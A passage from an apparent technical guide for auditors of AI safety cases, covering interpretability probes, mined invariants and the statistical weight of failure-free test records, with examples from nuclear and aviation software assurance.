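Sparse autoencoders find patterns without using data on outcomes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "legal language". The label is a claim about what is happening when the feature is active.

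Evidence on how well these patterns carry over to new data is mixed. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that estimated language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on data from a different source. The probes had apparently picked up on topics and languages that correlated with high scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a similar finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes for whether a statement is true fail on something as basic as negation, perhaps because they respond to features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

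Probes can also fail on new forms of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes on Google's Gemini that performed poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes and sparse autoencoders can both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, if the training data pair concept A with B and B with C, both methods can fail when A and C appear together.

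Some patterns carry over to new kinds of input. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one kind of grammatical error usually worked on others, but accuracy was higher on the kind they were trained on, by 14% on average at the critical words and about 7% at the end of the sentence. *H-Probes* (2026) found that probes for tree structures one or two levels deep also worked on trees of three or four levels. For image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on sparse features did better on unfamiliar images than those built on the original activations, except in one older network.

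Grammar and tree structure may be easier cases, because researchers can vary them while keeping the topic fixed. This is much harder to do for truth or proficiency, and probably for most properties in a safety case. A held-out score from the same data source is therefore weak evidence that a regularity will hold in operation. The auditor should ask for a test that differs from the training data in the same ways that the operating data will.

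### Where the match with program mining fails

| | Daikon | Prophecy | Activation patterns | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Relations among up to three variables | Neurons on, off, or past a threshold → chosen output | Neurons on or off for one class | Weighted sum past a threshold → behaviour |
| Recorded values | Variables at entry, exit or loop | One layer's activations, and whether the output property held | State of each neuron on inputs of one class | One layer's activations at one token, and the outcome |
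| What discards a candidate | One violation | One exception in the training data | A neuron that varies more than δ allows | Nothing; errors lower a score |
| Guard against coincidence | Probability of passing by chance | Support and held-out precision | Test images from all classes | Held-out accuracy and control tasks |

A control task tests whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels for the inputs as well as it learns the real ones. If it can, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

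As the third row shows, only Prophecy, like Daikon, rejects a rule for a single exception, and even its developers sometimes relax this requirement. In one experiment, Gopinath and colleagues used mined rules to let the network skip its remaining layers whenever a rule applied. They accepted rules that were right on at least 98% of validation images. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. That is a reasonable trade for speed, but a rule that may be wrong on up to 2% of validation images is not an invariant. If a safety case calls it one, the auditor should ask how many exceptions it has.

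Sparse features also differ from Daikon's invariants in needing labels. Daikon's "x ≤ y" has a fixed meaning, and anyone can check it against the program, whereas a feature's label is someone's interpretation of a sample of texts, added after the mining. The label can be wrong even if the feature accompanied the behaviour every time, and later tests, such as paraphrasing the text, may expose the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, lists several ways in which sparse autoencoders go wrong. For instance, two training runs on the same model can yield different features, and a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature does not activate on cases its label covers. A safety case that relies on a feature therefore needs evidence both that the behaviour follows when the feature is active and that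 the label describes the feature correctly.

### Invariants of training runs

The program that trains a network is ordinary code with named variables, so mining applies to it more directly than to the network itself. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which mines invariants from training runs that went well and checks them during new ones. In a safety case, TrainCheck's results are evidence about whether the training code ran as intended, but a correctly trained network can still behave badly.

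TrainCheck looks for silent errors, which produce no error message but can make the trained model worse. One occurred in 2022 during the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model, on 384 processors. Several processors each held a copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A bug made them diverge, and nobody noticed for ten days because the usual measures of progress looked normal.

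The relevant invariant is that the copies hold equal values. A naive version, "weights on different processors are equal", failed 38 times for every time it held, because the training program deliberately splits most layers between processors. Daikon's ordinary procedure would drop such a candidate at the first failure. TrainCheck instead compares the cases where the candidate held with those where it failed and looks for a condition that separates them completely. If it finds none, it discards the candidate as a likely coincidence. Here it found that the separating condition is that the program has not marked the weight as split. TrainCheck mined this invariant from a run on just two processors.

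Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that watched for unusual movements in the usual measures caught two. According to *torchtest2* (2026), most of the errors arose in distributed training, compilers and frameworks, so the result may not carry over to mistakes in a developer's own code. TrainCheck missed a miscount that ended training early and a fault in saving the model, because it does not track ordinary numbers or local variables. The researchers also applied it to unexplained problems that users had reported, and it helped them find six previously unknown bugs.

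On training programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck had a false positive rate below 2% when it had mined its invariants from five or six similar programs, and below 5% when it had mined them from two or three. These rates aren't comparable with Daikon's 76% on large Java projects, because in the TrainCheck tests an invariant counted as false only if one of the validation programs happened to violate it.

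When TrainCheck infers invariants from a single program, it makes the same mistake as Daikon and treats constants specific to that program as invariants. In one of the six bug hunts, it used invariants from one example program and reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Seven of the 48 concerned such constants, including a setting that was always 0.5 in the example.

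## What a record without failures is worth

An auditor usually receives a mined property, whether from a program or a network, with a count of the cases checked and a statement that none violated it. If those cases resemble the ones the system will encounter in use, the count gives an upper bound on how often the property can fail, but it is much weaker evidence that the property never fails.

### The 3/n bound

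Suppose a property fails with probability p on one use drawn at random from the operating distribution. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A property that fails often would need a lot of luck to pass a long series of tests. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which the chance of that luck has dropped to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p.

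For 520 clean tests, the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 uses. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for checking whether a language model refuses them, has 520 prompts, and Kaur (2026) uses it as a running example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The 1,000 clean runs of the division function would give a bound of 0.30%.

An auditor can also start from a target and work out how many clean tests it requires:

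| Target failure probability | Clean tests at 95% | Clean tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The 459 in the top row is also the number of samples Daikon needed in the earlier example before reporting "x is never zero", because its test for coincidence uses the same calculation.

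A 95% bound means that if p were above it, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time, not that p has a 95% chance of being below it. Some false properties will therefore pass if a tool submits thousands of them, as with Daikon's 1% limit.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the operating distribution, and that the checker detects every failure. The 61508 Association (2024), an industry group for the safety standard IEC 61508, specifies these conditions for statistical testing. Real tests often break them, and Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that wrongly assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

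### From a bound to evidence

An auditor usually has to judge a specific claim, and the useful number for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't bear on the claim, and a ratio close to 0 means it strongly supports the claim.

Suppose a developer claims to have halved a model's rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.05%, and offers 520 clean tests as evidence. Kaur's formula gives:

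```
ratio = ((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))^520 ≈ 0.77
```

An auditor who began at even odds would still see a 44% chance that the rate is 0.1%. If the claim were a reduction from 1% to 0.5%, 458 clean tests would be enough for a ratio of 0.1, and the auditor's estimate of the chance that the rate is still 1% would fall from 50% to 9%.

The expected number of failures explains the difference. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 tests produce 0.52 and 0.26 failures on average, so a clean record is likely either way. At 1% and 0.5%, 458 tests produce 4.6 and 2.3. A clean record is about e^(−d) times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, where d is the difference between the two expected numbers. A tenfold update therefore requires a d of about 2.3, which takes 4,602 tests at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

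Kaur derives how small the ratio should be from the auditor's starting odds and the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If the odds start even and approving an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the auditor should ask for a ratio of 1/100. For a claim that the developer has halved the failure rate, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean tests if the old rate was 1%, 9,204 if it was 0.1% and 92,097 if it was 0.01%.

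Kaur also reports that a clean record of 520 tests is stronger evidence than a single failure in 520 when the claim is that the failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The algebra is correct, but the comparison is easy to misread, because a single failure also supports the claim, though more weakly. The auditor would expect about five failures if the claim were false and between two and three if it were true. One failure in 520 tests counts against a claimed halving only if the old rate was below about 0.27%. This doesn't help a developer who claims that an invariant always holds, because one genuine violation refutes that claim whatever the failure rate.

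### Rates that testing cannot reach

If a developer can afford at most N tests, there is a failure rate below which even a perfect record is nearly worthless. Rearranging the approximation gives that rate. If the claim is that the developer has halved the failure rate, and the auditor wants a ratio no larger than τ, the old rate must be at least:

```
p_min ≈ −ln τ / (0.5 × N)
```

With N = 100,000 and τ = 0.5, p_min is about 0.000014, or 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, 100,000 tests without a failure will not double the odds in favour of the claim. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Sets of that size can support useful claims about harms that occur once in a hundred uses, but are far too small for harms that occur once in a hundred thousand.

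A developer can sometimes get around this limit by counting a more common event. If the checker flags borderline answers as well as harmful ones, the rate of flagged answers goes up and the same number of tests becomes more informative. But the evidence is then about borderline answers, and the developer still has to explain how these relate to the harmful ones.

Using tests that better distinguish unsafe systems from acceptable ones is usually more promising than running more tests. Kaur's formula uses only the probability that a test exposes a failure in an unsafe system and the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, that result is 1/9 as likely for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). Matching that evidence with random prompts would take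 about 4,400 clean tests if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure in an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance in an acceptable one.

The strength of a failed campaign as evidence depends on how often the team beats acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. If a second team also beats 90% of unsafe models but 85% of acceptable ones, five independent failed campaigns give a ratio of (0.10/0.15)^5, or 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. Kaur chose these figures to illustrate the formula and did not measure them. A hundred prompts from one attacker, each adapted to the last answer, count as one trial.

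Both probabilities have to be estimated. For the first, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the flaw. An auditor of a mined property can similarly ask the developer to plant violations and count how many the test suite detects.

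Another way to learn more from each test is to record how close the system came to failing. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) recommends RoMA, a tool that does this for neural networks. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold. The estimate can be far below 3/n even if no test crossed the threshold. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact counts on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution. An auditor who sees a failure probability well below 3/n should therefore ask for evidence that the curve fits at the extremes, where there are few or no observations.

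### Prior belief that there are no exceptions

So far, both rival hypotheses have been failure rates above zero. But calling a property an invariant means claiming that its failure rate is exactly zero, and some properties do have no exceptions. An auditor can account for this possibility with Bayes' theorem by giving it a prior probability.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a property has no exceptions and a 50% chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses. A property without exceptions always passes 3,000 tests. The rival passes them with probability 0.999^3000, or about 0.05. The updated probability of no exceptions is therefore:

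```
0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95
```

The result depends heavily on both of the auditor's assumptions. The table gives the probability of no exceptions after 3,000 clean tests:

| Prior probability of no exceptions | Rival fails 1 in 1,000 | Rival fails 1 in 10,000 | Rival fails 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 13% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% | 51% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 90% |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. No realistic number of clean tests would distinguish a program with one such fault from a program with none.

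For mined properties, measured error rates could supply the prior probabilities. Arvan and colleagues judged 24% of Daikon's held invariants and 82% of Oca's to be valid. If a false invariant fails once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 new tests without a failure would raise those probabilities to 86% and 99%. These figures are probably too high, because the false invariants in that study had already survived the projects' own tests, which would have removed many of those that fail often. The remaining false invariants should therefore fail less often than typical false candidates, unless the new tests cover situations that the old ones missed.

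Any particular choice of rival rate is hard to justify in a safety case. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to avoid the choice by finding the worst-case rate, the one that makes the system least likely to get through a given number of future uses without failure. This rate is somewhere between the extremes, because a system that failed once in ten uses would almost certainly have failed during testing, and one that failed once in ten million would be unlikely to fail in the next few thousand uses.

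If the prior probability that failure is impossible is 50%, and 3,000 tests pass without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 3,000 uses without one is at least 83%. The worst case is a system that, if it can fail, does so about once in 3,400 uses. With a prior of 90%, the chance is at least 97%. The lower bound weakens over more uses. With the 50% prior, it is only 60% for the next 30,000 uses, and it falls towards 50% as the number of uses grows.

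The probability of operating without failure never falls below the prior probability that the property has no exceptions, because a property without exceptions holds through any amount of use. This is the main attraction of the approach for a long-lived system. To be 90% sure of 10,000 uses without failure, a developer could show either a failure probability of at most about 1 in 100,000 per use or a 90% chance that no faults exist.

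But the same method does not raise confidence that the property is an invariant. A property with a tiny failure rate would pass the tests almost as often as one without exceptions, so in the worst case the probability of no exceptions stays at the prior. The 95% in the first calculation came from assuming that a property with exceptions fails once in 1,000 uses.

A seemingly cautious assumption can also be generous. Auditors who know nothing about a failure probability might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Confidence then grows very quickly, even though the expected failure rate starts at 50%, because a few clean tests rule out the high rates. Under this prior, 4,602 clean uses are enough to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, keep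 only a few coarse features of the same prior and find the least favourable distribution that fits them. The requirement then rises to about 39,000 to 47,000 clean uses, depending on the features they keep.

A single failure reduces the probability that the property has no exceptions to zero. If the auditor has no other evidence about how often a faulty system fails, the worst-case guarantee also disappears. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, since engineers usually withdraw a supposedly faultless product after a failure and look for the cause. Withdrawing the system and looking for the cause is also the right response to a violated invariant. The developer can still argue that the property fails rarely enough, but that is a different claim that needs its own evidence.

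### How a proof can justify the prior

The method only helps if the auditor has a good reason for the prior. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls software "possibly perfect" if it is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may never fail in a way that matters for safety. An assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect. The evidence for this estimate could include a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures.

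Littlewood and Rushby think probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for such software. The probability depends on how much of the system the proof covers, how complicated the rest is, and how much the assessor trusts the specification and the tools. They admit that nobody has experience in assessing these probabilities, so the range isn't a measured error rate for proofs.

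Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support a figure with data. A developer can point to earlier, similar products from the same process that turned out to have no faults, or combine the expected number of faults with the share that the verification method usually catches. Both are difficult because nobody can be certain that an old product had no faults. A long history without failures can show at most that any remaining faults cause failures very rarely, and Strigini and Povyakalo outline how to use that weaker premise instead.

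A partial proof can raise the prior probability that a property has no exceptions by ruling out some of the ways it might fail. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% chance of no exceptions, a 25% chance of exceptions among ordinary inputs, and a 25% chance of exceptions only among unusual ones. A verifier then proves the property for all ordinary inputs but reaches no result on the rest. If the auditor trusts the proof, it rules out the second possibility, and the probability of no exceptions rises to 50/75, or 67%. If the alternative is that the property fails once in 1,000 uses, a run of 3,000 clean tests would then raise that probability to about 98%, compared with 95% without the proof.

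The proof also shows where to test. If unusual inputs make up 1% of use, 99 of every 100 tests drawn from ordinary operation check something already proven. Suppose the developer instead draws 3,000 tests only from the unusual inputs, in the proportions in which they occur, and all of them pass. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.1% for unusual inputs and 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for all use. Without the proof, reaching that overall bound would take about 300,000 tests with no failures. The calculation depends on the 1% figure being right, which is a claim about the operating distribution.

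Littlewood and Rushby's case for a high prior depends on the system being simple, and a large neural network is not. A clean record from a similar network is weaker support than one from a similar small program, because training can produce quite different internal behaviour each time. An auditor should therefore be reluctant to accept a high prior for a learned system unless a proof covers at least part of the domain.

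### How older industries set the bar

Safety engineers have made these calculations for decades, often with discouraging results. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

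They show that an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Prior knowledge could shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence would then have to come from that knowledge. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours and is prepared to test for a thousand essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

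Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is no higher than one in a billion would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

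Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process them quickly in testing. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. Many AI systems can run tests quickly and in parallel, so computing time may be less of an obstacle than it was for aircraft software. But someone or something still has to decide whether each result is a failure, and they note that this often takes longer than running the program.

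Nuclear regulators responded by limiting claims about software reliability in safety cases. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Rushby give about the same figure as the lowest that statistical testing can feasibly show. In the table above, that figure corresponds to 30,000 or 46,000 clean tests.

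Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, shows how engineers can work within such a limit. It has two systems that can each shut down the reactor, and the primary one runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and Rushby recount that nobody thought it plausible to claim that this much code was fault-free, and that the requirement was a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 demands. Showing this at 95% confidence would take 2,995 simulated demands without a failure, or 4,603 at 99%. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a programme to test representative equipment as part of the safety demonstration. A parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B* confirms that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator use the software without an acceptable safety case.

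The secondary system is much simpler and can work correctly without software. An engineer can't multiply the two systems' failure probabilities, because both may fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the probability that the complex system fails on a demand by the probability that the simple one has any fault at all, which is valid because a system without faults handles the difficult demands too. If the first probability is 1 in 1,000 and the second is 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the shared requirements, for a total of 2 in 100,000. The same reasoning could apply to a neural network with a backup simple enough to prove correct, if the backup can make the system safe by itself.

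Other standards let a developer rely on experience from ordinary use. Under the "proven in use" rules of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, a long enough operating history can replace some of the evidence about how engineers developed a component. The hours required for the lowest and highest safety levels are as follows, with the IEC figures calculated from the failure rate that each level permits in continuous operation:

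| Standard and level | Failures per hour, at most | Confidence | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 460,000 |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 460 million |
| ISO 26262, level A | 1 in 10 million | 70% | 12 million |
| ISO 26262, level D | 1 in 1 billion | 70% | 1.2 billion |

The car standard's confidence level is much lower. A component that averages one failure per billion hours has a 30% chance of completing 1.2 billion hours without a failure. At 95% confidence, the same record shows only that the rate is below 2.5 failures per billion hours. Still, car makers can plausibly collect the hours, since a million cars driven 300 hours a year reach 1.2 billion in four years.

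For most other products, the highest levels are out of reach. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at level 4, while another part of the standard notes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. A research report from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, concluded that no single method can accurately estimate software reliability on its own.

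Aircraft certification seems to manage with far less testing than the target implies. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) offer a hypothesis to explain this. There might be 1,000 test flights, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more across its whole fleet. But certifiers initially need confidence only in the first few months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet, and so on. The first step relies on a high prior probability that the software has no dangerous faults, which certifiers get from the developer's assurance work. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers whether they find this explanation plausible.

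A staged release of an AI system could follow the same pattern, but each stage would need a stated target. Levy and Perl find that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American and Chinese frameworks specify an acceptable failure probability. They propose that a public authority set one, along with the range of inputs it covers, before testing starts. Without such a target, an auditor can calculate what a clean record shows but can't judge whether that is enough.

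The record also applies only to one version of the system. After a failure, a developer might retrain the model and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad describe a stricter rule from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. If all failure rates are equally likely at the start, one failure raises the total number of uses needed for 99% confidence that the next 46 will be free of failures from 4,602 to 9,229. Even this rule is not strict enough if the repair made the system worse, which is a real possibility when retraining changes millions of weights at once.

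## When a record without failures misleads

The bounds in the previous section hold only if the developer chose the property before seeing the results, the tests were independent and typical of use, and the system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If any of these conditions isn't met, the record looks the same, but the true failure probability can be many times higher than the bound.

### Properties chosen because they passed

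Prophecy mined a rule for the digit 2 from a digit-reading network. The rule applied to 917 images and had no exceptions. If an auditor treated those images as independent tests of the rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be 0.33%. Gopinath and colleagues report a precision of 94.7% on held-out images, so the rule failed on 5.3% of those it applied to, about sixteen times the bound.

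The bound doesn't apply because Prophecy discards any rule with an exception in the training data, so even the false rules it reports have no exceptions there. The size of a rule's support is still some evidence for it, but how much depends on how many other conditions the tool could have chosen.

If that precision is a misprint and the rule had only about one exception in 200 images, the example is weak evidence, because a rule that met the 0.33% bound would do that badly about half the time. The CLIP rule for correct labels is a clearer example. Its support of 277 would give a bound of 1.1%, but it was wrong on 33% of new images.

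An auditor can correct for the number of candidates. Suppose a tool considers k false candidates that each fail with probability p. The chance that at least one of them passes n tests is at most k times the chance for a single candidate. Setting that product to 5% gives:

```
k × (1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ (3 + ln k) / n
```

With n = 917, the bound is 0.33% for one candidate, 1.1% for a thousand and 1.8% for a million. The rule for 2 uses the on/off states of a layer with 32 neurons. For each neuron, a rule can require it to be on, require it to be off or ignore it, so there are 3^32 possible rules, or about 1.9 quadrillion. Correcting for all of them raises the bound to about 4%. Counting every possible rule is cautious, but counting only the rules that the tool printed would make the bound far too low.

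Gopinath and colleagues mined the digit rules from the standard training images, which the network had already learned from. A network tends to do better on those images than on new ones, and correcting for the number of rules does not account for that.

Fresh data solves both problems. If the rule applied to 917 new images and had no exceptions, the 0.33% bound would be justified. Finding 917 such images would take about 60,000 new digits, because the rule applied to only 917 of the 60,000 training images. The new data stays fresh for only one round of selection. If a developer tries 50 rules on it and reports the ones that pass, the auditor should apply the correction with k = 50.

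The usual sign of selection is a report that gives a property's support but doesn't say how many candidates the tool tried or which data it used to choose among them. Developers can select whole models in the same way, for instance by retraining until a model shows no failures on a public benchmark. Kaur recommends that developers register their target rates and decision criteria in advance, and that independent bodies hold some test sets under controlled access.

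### Tests that depend on one another

Failures often come in streaks. If a system fails on a certain kind of input and such inputs tend to arrive together, a tester may see a long run of successes just because none of them arrived during the test. Salako and Zhao represent this with a model in which the outcome of each test depends on the one before. The system fails on a share p of tests overall, and a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. The probability of n clean tests is then:

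```
(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)
```

If λ = p, a failure makes the next one no more likely, and the formula reduces to the familiar (1 − p)^n. If λ = 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so a system that passes the first test passes them all. For a system that fails on 1 test in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean tests rises steeply with λ:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of 3,000 clean tests |
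|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent tests) | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 99.9% |

Auditors seldom know λ, but they may have some doubt about independence. In Salako and Zhao's example, the target is a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, which was the requirement for the simpler of the two shutdown systems at Sizewell B. The assessor sees a 5% chance that failures cluster and a 5% chance that they are spread out more evenly than independent failures would be. Salako and Zhao then find the lowest confidence in the target that is consistent with these beliefs. For an assessor who starts out 63% confident, their formula gives:

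| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Worst-case confidence with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Worst-case confidence peaks at about 22,000 clean tests and then falls towards zero, even though no test has failed. Nearly all of the fall comes from the 5% chance of clustering, because the doubt about evenly spread failures has almost no effect.

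A system that fails independently once in 100,000 uses on average easily meets the target, but has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests. A system whose failure probability is just above the target, but whose failures would all come in one unbroken streak, has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million tests. The assessor initially thought this second kind of system unlikely, but as tests accumulate without a failure, it becomes a better explanation of the record than any system that meets the target and has occasional independent failures.

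The worst case is severe in that it assigns all the clustering to systems that miss the target. Its least favourable beliefs also change with the number of tests, so the table does not show how one person's opinion would change. But a fixed set of beliefs of the same kind would also give a result near zero after enough tests. The effect disappears if the tests are known to be independent. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst-case probability of future operation without failure then only rises as clean tests accumulate.

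A simpler calculation gives a curve that levels off. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a property has no exceptions. If it does have exceptions, there is a 5% chance that the tests can't expose them, perhaps because the checker has the same misunderstanding as the system. After a very long clean record, the only remaining alternative is a false property with blind tests:

```
0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95
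```

Further tests can't raise the probability above this ceiling, because the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.05. If the exceptions would otherwise show up once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 clean tests bring the probability to 91%, and the next million raise it by only four percentage points.

The two curves differ because the simpler calculation gives some prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. A property without exceptions passes every test, so a longer record never counts against it. Salako and Zhao instead spread the prior smoothly over failure rates above zero, so every system that meets the target and has independent failures would eventually fail. If 10% of their prior went to a system that cannot fail, the worst-case confidence would level off at 10/(10 + 5), or 67%, instead of falling to zero. Their preliminary results also suggest this. An auditor with no good reason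 to think exceptions might be impossible should therefore be wary of a record that seems too long for an ordinary good system.

Raising the ceiling requires evidence about the tests. To go from even odds to 99% confidence, the auditor must believe there is no more than about a 1% chance that the tests are blind to violations. If a developer plants 299 violations and the test suite catches them all, that supports a 1% upper limit on the share it misses, provided the planted violations resemble real ones.

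An auditor can't detect clustering from a record without failures, and so has to look at how the developer produced the tests. Kaur notes that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, so a model tends to pass or fail a whole family together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. For 520 prompts in families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the prompts count as about 153 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur regards this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a final figure.

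Adding paraphrases barely helps. With the same correlation, 10,000 prompts from 20 templates count as only 196 independent tests, so a developer would do better to write new templates. Resetting the system between tests also helps, because it stops one test from affecting the next.

The auditor should also ask what the developer counted as a test. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early language model, in which Anthropic reported answers worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report in the card how many were bad. Users receive individual answers, so a safety case needs the proportion of answers that were bad, which can't be calculated from the card.

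### Inputs unlike those in use

In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, exactly half (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) have an odd number of prime factors.

C. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at n = 906,150,257. Someone checking each n in turn would have seen more than 906 million successes before the first failure. The usual formula would have put the failure probability below about 1 in 300 million, yet the conjecture fails for most of the next 338,000 values of n.

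The checks up to that point prove the conjecture for every n they cover. Using them to estimate a failure rate for larger numbers is a mistake, because they were not a random sample of the cases the conjecture is about. They were also far from independent, since each step in n adds only one number to the count.

For a learned system, the equivalent mistake is to test it on one mix of inputs and deploy it on another. Kaur measured such a difference by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that real users sent to chatbots. On one measure of shared wording, the similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18, while their similarity to the real queries was 0.057. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result.

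The benchmarks may still be well designed, since they are meant to imitate attacks and the comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can yet say how well the benchmarks represent them. But a clean score on the benchmarks can't be turned into a failure rate for ordinary users without further argument. Developers of safety tools face the same difficulty, as with the Gemini probes that did poorly on longer inputs.

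If the tests never cover a share u of the inputs that occur in use, the record places no limit on failures there, and the overall bound after n clean tests is roughly 3/n + u. For example, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.1%. If 2% of use falls outside what the tests cover, the bound becomes 2.1%, and more tests from the old mix cannot bring it below 2%. Inputs that the tests include but under-represent are less of a problem. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most ten times the bound from the tests.

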